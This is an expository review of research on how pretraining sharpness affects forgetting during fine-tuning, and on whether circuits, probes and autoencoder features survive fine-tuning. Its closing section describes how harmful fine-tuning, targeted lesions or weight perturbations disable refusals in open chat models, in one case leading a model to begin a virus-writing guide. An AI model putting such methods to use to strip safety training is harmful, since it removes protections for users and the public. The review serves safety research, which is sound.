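Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from a standard approximation. Let L be the loss on pretraining text, which for a language model is the logarithm of perplexity. For a small change Δ,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The gradient g is the slope of the loss, and the Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes from place to place. After long pretraining the slope is close to zero, so the middle term nearly vanishes. That leaves

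forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature in that direction. Moving twice as far costs four times as much, and moving in a direction with twice the curvature costs twice as much.

Curvature differs enormously between directions. Trained networks typically have a few stiff directions and a great many that are almost flat, according to *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026). Suppose a model has 1,000 directions, one with a curvature of 100 and 999 with a curvature of 0.01. A step of length 1 along the sharp direction costs ½ × 100 = 50. A random step of the same length puts, on average, a thousandth of its squared length into each direction, so its average cost is

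½ × (100 + 999 × 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.055.

The step along the sharp direction does about 900 times as much damage. A short step that lies partly along this direction can therefore do more damage than a long random one. For example, if fine-tuning moves the weights by only 0.1, but a quarter of the step's squared length lies along the sharp direction, the damage is about 0.125.

The damage from random noise depends on the average curvature over all directions, while forgetting depends on the curvature in the one direction fine-tuning takes. Models with the same average curvature can differ in that direction. If the sharp direction had a curvature of 50 and the others 0.06, a random step would still raise the loss by 0.055, but a step along the sharp direction would raise it by 25 instead of 50. So noise tolerance predicts forgetting only if models with low average curvature also tend to be flat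 in the directions that fine-tuning takes. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so only experiments can show whether it holds.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula describes the loss near the trained weights, but a large lesion can move the weights far from there. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, zeroing any one of the four critical neurons raised the loss by at most 0.033. Under the formula, four changes that each raise the loss equally do the most harm together when they all point the same way, which makes the distance four times as long and the increase in loss 16 times as large. Zeroing all four neurons should therefore have raised the loss by at most about 0.53. It rose by 11.4, so the curvature around the intact model does not predict what happens when the last of the four is removed.

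For fine-tuning, the formula tends to err the other way, overestimating the damage. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured loss in models of 60 million weights that they had fine-tuned on computer code. The predictions were accurate when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was low, and got worse as the learning rate or the length of pretraining increased. Watts and colleagues treat the formula as a rough upper limit on forgetting.

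Predicting which individual facts a model will forget is harder. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) made small changes to the weights of models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They used a linear approximation to predict the effect on each fact's margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and its strongest rival. For small weight changes, predicted and measured changes in the margin correlated at 0.974 to 0.998. Yet five predictions of forgetting based on this approximation failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any on which they had validated the approximation.

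Su and Zhang could still guarantee an upper bound on the probability of forgetting some facts. They estimated how much a fact's response to nudges shifts over a fine-tuning run and compared that with the fact's distance from being forgotten. A bound that ignored this shift failed in 14 of 112 test conditions, always on facts whose shift was at least as large as their distance. A bound that accounted for the shift covered fewer facts but never failed.

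### Catastrophic overtraining

The main evidence that damage from noise and damage from fine-tuning go together comes from a harmful side effect of long pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens did 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on school science questions. It performed about as well as a copy that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

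The effect did not appear in OLMo models with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the small model. If the effect depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, the larger model would need roughly 17 trillion tokens to show the same decline.

These copies came from a single training run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than the amount of text they had seen. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every one. Then they damaged each model in two ways:

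- They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more text a model had seen, the more its perplexity rose.
- They fine-tuned with a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code, question answering and other tasks. Perplexity on the original kind of text again rose more in the models with longer pretraining.

In both cases, more pretraining at first gave a better model even after the damage, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew. Past a certain point, more pretraining gave a worse model after the damage. This point came earlier with stronger noise or higher learning rates. Even when the learning rate was tuned separately for each model to do as well as possible on the new task, very long pretraining worsened perplexity on the original text for four of the six tasks, and on the new task itself for two.

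Springer and colleagues also proved that this must happen in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also makes the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, which adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. With a width of 100 and noise of 0.1, learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 25, and noise adds back 10. For a feature of strength 1, the reduction is 1 and the increase is 2, so a network subject to noise would have a lower loss without that feature. Longer pretraining adds more of these weak features.

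*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) offers separate support, reporting that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable in OLMo and in MultiBERT, an older language model, so that small disturbances change the results more. In small vision models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable.

### The part played by the learning rate

The amount of text may be only part of the cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of the effect to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining.

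A simple example with one weight w and the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, shows why. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηh). The weight settles towards zero only if h is below 2/η. If h is above 2/η, the weight overshoots by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, training therefore can't settle in a valley with a curvature above 20. Lowering the rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 200, so training can settle in much sharper valleys. Language models are trained with more complicated methods, so this limit may not apply to them exactly.

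Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much a model's predictions changed, so their sharpness is a measure of lesion tolerance. They tested five language models with public copies from different stages of pretraining. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, with the rate lowered only at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

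The timing is persuasive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove a cause. Lowering the learning rate also can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found that those with more pretraining were more fragile. Both the length of pretraining and the final learning rate probably matter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes furthest in applying this, by not lowering the learning rate at all during pretraining.

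The learning rate during fine-tuning also affects how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about one billion weights until they fitted the new data equally well. Models fine-tuned with a higher learning rate had lost more of their general ability.

### Making models flatter on purpose

Models pretrained for different lengths of time also differ in many other ways, so changing sharpness directly is a better test. Watts and colleagues changed it using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights where the loss stays low even after such a move.

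In models of 20 to 150 million weights, SAM reduced the damage from random noise, from fine-tuning, and from rounding every weight to 4 bits, a common way to shrink a model that leaves each weight only 16 possible values. In one comparison, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM, although both models learned the code equally well. For models trained on 24 billion tokens, SAM reduced rounding damage from 0.14 to 0.08. Its advantage on all three kinds of damage was greatest after the longest pretraining.

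To check that the SAM models didn't forget less just because they had learned less, Watts and colleagues compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning. The SAM models still forgot less. Raising the peak learning rate in pretraining and shortening the period at the end when it is lowered are simpler changes that also reduced forgetting. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best model before fine-tuning, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the least forgetting.

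The largest test started from OLMo-2-1B, a newer OLMo model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion tokens, once with the usual method and once with SAM. The SAM version scored lower on a set of benchmarks, 42.9 against 43.2. The table shows how much less the SAM version then lost from each change.

| Change to OLMo-2-1B | Reduction in damage with SAM |
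|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (following instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | None |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 40% |

This is the strongest evidence that noise tolerance and resistance to forgetting have a common cause. In models of 60 million weights, Watts and colleagues also measured the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning had actually taken, and SAM had lowered it. The average curvature and the curvature that matters for fine-tuning did fall together there. But they tested noise only in the small models, and the failure on music shows that a model can be flatter on the whole without being better protected against a particular dataset. (Unlearning methods use sharpness-aware training too, to make removed knowledge harder to restore.)

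### Basins and cliffs

The difference between random and chosen directions is much more pronounced in larger models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of noise to Qwen2.5-7B and tested the model at each step. Its scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed at 0.76 and 0.84 until the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0015 per weight. Its coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. They call the region in which an ability hardly changes a "basin". Because nearly every random direction gave the same pattern, they call this the "most-case landscape".

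The flat floor appears partly because answers were counted only as right or wrong. When probabilities were scored instead, the loss rose smoothly from the start, as the curvature formula would suggest. But the scoring doesn't seem to fully explain the flatness, because noisy models inside the basin often phrased their reasoning differently and still reached the right answer.

Chen and colleagues then searched for the direction of weight change that does the most damage. Along it, every ability was gone at the smallest distance they plotted. Random steps within the basin miss this drop because they are spread across billions of other directions. In a model with seven billion weights, noise of 0.003 per weight moves the model a total distance of about 251, but typically only 0.003 along any one fixed direction.

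Fine-tuning falls between these extremes, and where it falls depends on the data. Chen and colleagues compared three cases by moving Qwen2.5-7B along the direction that each fine-tuning run had taken:

- For benign fine-tuning, they used an official later version of the same model, trained on data similar to the original. Moving in its direction did about as little harm as moving in a random one.
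- For ordinary fine-tuning, they trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers that differs more from the original data. The basin in this direction was narrower and its sides steeper.
- For harmful fine-tuning, they took ten training steps on dangerous requests with compliant answers. Safe behaviour collapsed quickly in this direction, but mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as in a random direction.

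Fine-tuning can change a model's weights in a direction that is close to the worst case for one ability and harmless for the others. This makes a single score for the model's overall tolerance less useful, so some researchers separately measure the basin for safe behaviour, which is the range of weight changes over which the model stays safe.

How far a model moves also matters. The table gives distances for Qwen2.5-7B.

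| Change | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| Official later version | 152 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Harmful examples | 0.071 |

Ordinary fine-tuning thus changes the weights only slightly, but in a direction that does more damage than a random change of the same size. The change is usually small enough to leave most abilities intact, but its direction explains why they are sometimes lost.

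Chen and colleagues proved that tolerance to noise puts some limit on the harm from any fine-tuning, even in the worst direction. If a model scores p on average under noise of size σ, and fine-tuning then moves it a distance D, its average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.001 leaves a guaranteed score of about 0.83, and a move of 0.003 leaves 0.61. By a distance of 0.01 the guarantee is down to 0.02. Every fine-tuning run in the table went further than that, including the one on harmful examples. So the theorem is correct but says almost nothing about real fine-tuning, and the practical case for noise tolerance rests on experiments.

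One such experiment agrees with the SAM results. Chen and colleagues pretrained two copies of a small GPT-2 model, adding fresh random noise to one copy's weights at each training step. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised the ordinary copy's loss on its pretraining text from 2.94 to 3.49, and the noise-trained copy's from 2.97 to 3.37. The noise-trained copy therefore forgot about a quarter less, and it learned the new material almost as fast.

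A second result seems to contradict catastrophic overtraining. Chen and colleagues found that their small model's basin widened as pretraining went on, and they suggest that very long training might make models more robust. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues stopped much earlier, at roughly 160 tokens per weight, while Springer and colleagues' main series of models ran from about 130 to more than 4,000. Basins may widen at first and narrow later. Larger models also have wider basins, which would fit the absence of catastrophic overtraining in the larger OLMo. The basin of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, for example, is nearly twice as wide as that of the seven-billion-weight one.

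### Familiar material

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) give a model's sharpness a much smaller role in explaining forgetting. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, they argue that what a model retains depends on when it was first trained on the material. They trained models of 135 million and one billion weights in three stages. In one version, the stages were general web text, texts about music, and texts about chemistry. The chemistry stage made the models forget some of what they had learned about music.

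Some models had already trained on part of the music texts, mixed into the web text of the first stage. This made almost no difference after the second stage, since all the models had trained on music until they stopped improving. After the chemistry stage, however, models performed better on music the more of it they had trained on in the first stage. Extra training does not explain this benefit, because it remained when Feng and colleagues gave every model exactly one pass through the music texts. Moving some of those texts into the first stage made the models worse at music right after the second stage but better after the chemistry stage.

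The proposed explanation comes from analysing a linear network like the one in the overtraining proof. A network trained on music early can build features that only music uses. Chemistry texts never activate those features, so training on chemistry produces no gradient to change them. A network trained on music late has to adapt features it already uses for other things, and training on chemistry then overwrites them.

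In the curvature formula, this claim concerns the direction of Δ. The loss on music may rise steeply when the weights move along the music features, but that does no harm if fine-tuning never moves them that way. Two models could therefore tolerate random noise equally well and still forget very different amounts.

Forgetting can also depend on how familiar the new material is to the model. *MixSD* (2026) describes a way to teach a model new facts in wording the model itself would be likely to produce. Ordinary fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B all the facts in a small set, but its average on five general tests fell from 72.2% to 46.1%. With the more familiar wording, it learned 97% of the facts and averaged 72.4%. Both runs started from the same weights, so differences in the model's tolerance can't account for the gap. In the same experiments, the total distance the weights moved predicted forgetting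 poorly. A measure that counted movement in sensitive directions more heavily predicted it far better, as expected from the curvature argument. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses that argument to design a training method that protects the most sensitive directions.

How training moves from old to new data also affects forgetting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing old data into fine-tuning reduces forgetting significantly, and so does introducing the new data early. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues began fine-tuning on a blend of the old and new objectives and gradually shifted to the new one alone. This reduced the damage from overtraining in OLMo-1B, again without any change to the pretrained model.

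Familiarity and sharpness can both help explain forgetting, which depends on the curvature around the model and the path that fine-tuning takes. Watts and colleagues found that SAM helped their small models least on Tülu-3, probably because that dataset resembles the pretraining text and so causes less forgetting to begin with. Noise tolerance looks useful for predicting which of two versions of a model will forget more when fine-tuned on the same new data, but it is a poor predictor for comparing different datasets or different abilities in the same model.

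### From noise to deleted parts

Almost all of this evidence concerns noise and rounding, which change every weight a little. Springer et al. and Watts et al. both left pruning to future work, so nobody has shown that models that tolerate deleted units or layers also forget less.

There is good reason to doubt that tolerance to weight damage predicts forgetting, because even two kinds of damage can rank the same weights in opposite order. Adding noise of size s to a single weight with curvature h raises the loss by ½hs² on average, whatever the weight's value. Deleting the weight moves it from w to zero and raises the loss by ½hw². Suppose one weight has a value of 0.01 and a curvature of 100, and another has a value of 3 and a curvature of 1. Noise of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 on average for the first weight and 0.005 for the second, while deletion raises it by 0.005 for the first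 and 4.5 for the second.

Results in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* suggest the same in full-size LLMs. The critical neurons stayed the same through fine-tuning, which makes sense because the longer Alpaca run typically changed each weight of Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.00004, far too little to switch a neuron off. A model can evidently be extremely fragile to a targeted deletion without collapsing during fine-tuning.

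The closest result to a positive one involves dropout. When Feng and colleagues used dropout in the second stage of training, their small models retained more of what they learned in that stage after the third. Dropout also trains networks to work with missing units, so it may have made the models more tolerant of damage too, but the experiment didn't test them with parts removed.

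## Do interpretability findings still hold after fine-tuning?

Interpretability researchers usually study one fixed version of a model, but developers often go on to fine-tune it. Even if the model keeps an ability, it may no longer produce it in the same way. Whether a finding survives depends partly on what it claims. About GPT-2 Small's name task, for example, a researcher could claim that:

- the model detects the repeated name and copies the other one, which is a claim about its algorithm
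- particular attention heads do the copying, which is a claim about its parts
- a particular direction in the residual stream marks the repeated name, which is a claim about how the model represents something.

Fine-tuning could move the copying to other heads without changing the algorithm, or rotate the direction while the same heads keep their roles.

### An old circuit in fine-tuned models

Early evidence suggested that interpretability findings still hold after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B, an early Meta model, keeps track of objects in boxes. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and then asks what one of them contains, so guessing among the objects gives 14% accuracy. The paper traced the ability to 72 attention heads. Some find the relevant box's position in the list, others pass this information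 to the end of the prompt, and the rest use it to find and copy the object.

They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
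| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets with the same number of heads as the circuit scored about zero. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the original circuit alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B. The groups of heads also kept their roles. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the same parts of Llama-7B, its accuracy improved, so those parts evidently still represented positions in a way compatible with the original model.

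A new search in the arithmetic models found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included almost all of the original 72. The original circuit still achieved 88% or 89% of the full model's accuracy, but its heads made up only about 41% (72/175) of the larger circuits. A study that measures how many heads the old and new circuits share will therefore report much more change than one that tests whether the old circuit still works.

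### When fine-tuning teaches a new skill

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that their model initially did badly, whereas Llama-7B could already track objects before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem, which raised its accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 from 18% to about 80%. At each checkpoint, they looked for the 5% of connections that mattered most. The share of connections that changed between checkpoints was two to three times the share of components that changed.

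Some of this difference arises because a head stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so fine-tuning could replace nine of a head's ten connections without changing the list of parts. But the changed connections seem to matter for learning. When the team gave more trainable weights to the five layers whose connections had changed most, accuracy on the sums reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five random layers.

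Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found substantial change even in skills that a model had already mastered. They fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and added up how much the effect of each connection had changed:

distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|.

Circuits for tasks with over 85% initial accuracy still changed considerably during fine-tuning, though less than circuits for tasks the model hadn't mastered. Attention parts changed much more than MLP parts. The distance between the original and fine-tuned circuits could be large even if both used the same parts, for example if every effect grew by half. But in the circuit for choosing "he" or "she", fine-tuning replaced many of the most important parts.

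### The same algorithm in different heads

A model can keep using the same algorithm even when different attention heads take over carrying it out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Late in training, another head took over from the main "successor head", which supplies the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

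Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm itself by identifying the heads that played each role in the name task at every checkpoint they examined, then measuring how much each step depended on those heads. For example, they compared the effect of ablating the heads that steer the name movers with that of ablating everything that could influence the name movers. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

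This is good evidence that a model's algorithm can stay the same while the parts that implement it change, but only for one simple task. It also comes from pretraining, where the data stayed the same throughout and nothing pushed the model to lose its ability to do the task. Fine-tuning on unrelated data might not preserve the algorithm as well.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue from results like these that a claim about a specific neuron describes an implementation detail, and that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays constant. They acknowledge that even the algorithm can vary between training runs in some settings. The more abstract description is also less useful to an engineer who wants to monitor or disable a behavior and needs to know which parts of the network to look at.

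### Predicting a circuit before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning moves a circuit in a predictable way, researchers might be able to update an old finding without repeating the whole analysis. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to do this from the weights before fine-tuning. They first make a tiny change Δ to the weights by training on 1% of the new data at 1% of the normal learning rate. They then stretch this change by a factor K to imitate the full run. If E is a part's effect on the task and S is how fast that effect changes as the weights move, the prediction is

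E(after) ≈ E(before) + ½[S(start) + S(end)] · KΔ.

Suppose a part has an effect of 0.1, which grows by 0.02 per step of size Δ at the start and by 0.04 per step at the end. After K = 10 steps, the predicted effect is 0.1 + ½(0.02 + 0.04) × 10 = 0.4. A part that has a small effect now can therefore rank high in the prediction.

They compared the results with a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four simple language tasks. The circuit found before fine-tuning shared 9 to 12 of its top 50 parts with the circuit found afterwards, and the predicted circuit shared 14 to 18. Two random sets of 50 would share about one, so both circuits are informative about the fine-tuned one, but the predicted circuit still missed most of its top 50 parts. These misses may matter less than they seem, because the ten highest-ranked parts carried nearly 90% of the estimated effect.

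Chen, Zhu and Wang found a suitable range of K for each task by checking their predictions against the fully fine-tuned model, which nobody would have when making a real forecast. They also trained a small network to choose K, but it learned from the same kind of comparison.

In a practical test, only the top-ranked 20% of neurons were fine-tuned. Training the predicted neurons gave 98.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 55.8% for neurons chosen from the original model and 43.8% for random ones. But training every neuron gave only 15.7%, so the training settings probably didn't suit all the methods equally.

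### Separating a changed model from an unstable method

A circuit search uses a set of examples of the behavior being studied, and swapping a few of them for equivalent ones can produce a different circuit in the same model. Suppose a search includes a certain attention head 60% of the time, depending on the examples. Two searches of an unchanged model would then disagree about that head 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If the model were fine-tuned between the searches, a researcher could easily mistake this disagreement for an effect of fine-tuning.

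Noise in the circuit search may have affected the comparison of attention and MLP parts. *Navigating by Old Maps* reports that circuits from two random fifths of the data agreed much less for attention parts than for MLP parts, and it interprets low agreement as a sign that the model hasn't settled on a mechanism. But low agreement could also mean that the search is noisier for attention, which would make attention circuits appear to move more.

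Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to remove some of this noise. Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times with different deletions. It certifies a part as in the circuit if the search includes it in more than a share τ of the runs, and as out if the search excludes it that often. (The method also allows for sampling error.) It leaves all other parts undecided. The certified decisions then stay the same under any r additions, removals or swaps of examples, where r is

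log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the settings for their image models, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. Deleting 90% of the examples each time would raise r to 5 but leave the search with less data.

Leaving out the undecided parts did not reduce accuracy on the tasks tested. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit for the name task had 58% fewer connections than an ordinary one and was just as accurate. In an image classifier, certified circuits were about half the size of ordinary ones and raised accuracy from 83% to 95%.

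Anani and colleagues' guarantee applies to a fixed model, but researchers could certify a circuit before and after fine-tuning. If a part was certified as inside the circuit before fine-tuning and outside it afterward, a small difference in the examples could not explain the change. An undecided part would provide no evidence either way. The certificate proves only that the search gives a consistent answer, not that the circuit is correct.

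### Do probes and steering vectors carry over?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations along one direction to predict a property of the input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion weights to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. It then applied the probes unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of each model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

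Fine-tuning rotated the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one by 17° to 35°, but it barely reduced the probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one. AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of requests.

Geometry explains part of this. If the two groups of requests only rotate by an angle θ, the old direction keeps a share cos θ of the distance between them, which is still 0.82 at 35°. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that rotation alone would have left.

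A probe can also keep working after fine-tuning because it detects something superficial. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they partly detect alarming language, which any version of the model is likely to represent. AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a threshold chosen for the original model might produce more false alarms in the fine-tuned model even if the AUC is unchanged.

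A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to change the model's behavior. If a probe still works after fine-tuning, that is some evidence that a steering vector for the same concept will too, but it does not guarantee it. If fine-tuning rotates the concept's direction by 35°, adding the original vector at length 1 moves the stream by 0.82 along the new direction and by 0.57 at right angles to it, and later layers may respond to the change at right angles. The activations that Prakash and colleagues moved between models did have the expected effect, but they were outputs of particular heads on particular prompts rather than one fixed vector.

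### Do autoencoder features carry over?

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, often work on a fine-tuned model without retraining. Tsatsos cites a test by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. The transfer worked poorly for an early Gemma model. For Gemma 2 2B, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that inserting the reconstruction from an autoencoder trained on the base model added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's.

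*Gemma Scope* (2024) reports similarly good transfer for Gemma 2 9B. It suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and adds some chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, already relies on this kind of transfer by applying an autoencoder trained on the base version of GPT-4o to later versions of the model.

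The features active in a model can change considerably without this showing in its predictive performance. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. But when Chopra passed them through an autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity of the feature values fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer.

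If a large constant part dominates the activations, their cosine similarity can stay high after fine-tuning even when an autoencoder's features change a lot. Suppose the activations are (10, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 1) afterwards. The cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, although the last two numbers have swapped. If the features depend mainly on those two numbers, the swap will change them substantially. Features also switch on only above a threshold, so a small change in the activations can turn one on or off.

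Fine-tuning may mainly change a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of them, and that researchers can predict which ones beforehand. However, Chopra found that fine-tuning also disturbed features unrelated to the task.

Transfer can also fail completely. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the autoencoder trained on the original model reconstructed activations less accurately than setting them all to zero would, and about 80% of the features were gone. Penalizing changes to the activations during fine-tuning largely prevented this.

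An autoencoder can evidently still reconstruct most of a model's activations when the model no longer works. Borobia and colleagues applied an autoencoder trained on the intact Gemma 3 1B to pruned copies. It left 1.1% of the variation in activations unexplained in the intact model and only 2.4% after the pruning method Wanda had removed half the weights, even though that pruning had ruined the model's ability to predict text.

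### Does redundancy make findings more or less stable?

The redundancy that helps a network tolerate lesions could also make findings about its individual parts less likely to hold after fine-tuning. Suppose two heads contribute a and b to an output that should equal 1, and the loss is (a + b − 1)². Fine-tuning could move the heads from a = 1 and b = 0 to a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 without raising the loss at any point, so training would not counteract the change. If only one head could produce the output, any move away from 1 would raise the loss.

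The heads that swapped roles during Pythia's pretraining fit this explanation. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other parts compensate for a loss, may have kept performance steady, but they did not test this. Redundancy doesn't always cause roles to move to other heads, however. Prakash and colleagues dropped 18 of their initial 90 heads because each contributed so little, which suggests some overlap between heads. The remaining 72 still kept their roles after fine-tuning.

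None of these studies measured redundancy and circuit survival in the same models. The nearest comparison combines two sets of results on Pythia and the name task. Gupta and colleagues found that two small models fully compensated for losing their name-retrieving heads, while the 12-billion-weight model did not. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tended to have more stable circuits. Together, these results would be expected if redundancy lets heads change roles, but Tigges and colleagues followed circuits only during pretraining and in models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

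A direct test would measure how much the rest of the model compensates when each head is ablated before fine-tuning, then check whether the heads it compensates for most are the most likely to lose their roles. The test would have to ablate heads together as well as singly, because a search based on single ablations would always leave out two heads that are perfect copies of each other, and could even certify that they don't belong in the circuit.

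## Does safety training that survives lesions also survive fine-tuning?

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing a computer virus. This safety training mostly teaches the model to withhold knowledge, whereas unlearning tries to remove it. In many open models, refusals depend on a small share of the weights, so a targeted lesion can disable them with little harm to other abilities. Yet random noise added to all the weights can leave refusals intact. It would be useful if tolerance to either kind of damage predicted whether refusals survive fine-tuning, because anyone can fine-tune an open model, and even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

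### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to four chat models of seven or eight billion weights. They changed the trained weights θ to θ + αd, where d is a random direction scaled to the size of each layer, so α = 0.1 changes every layer by a tenth of its size. At each of about 20 values of α from −0.5 to 0.5, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and recorded S(α), the percentage it did not refuse.

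After small changes, the models refused as reliably as before. Beyond a certain point, refusals fell almost to zero, nearly in a single step. Peng and colleagues use the term "safety basin" for the region where the models keep refusing. All four models had one, and it was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version.

The test counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful, including the gibberish Llama 2 wrote outside the basin, near α = 0.5. Elsewhere outside the basin, the model was fluent but no longer refused. At α = −0.25, it solved an arithmetic problem correctly and started writing a guide to creating viruses. At α = +0.25, it still refused, so the basin was not symmetrical along this line.

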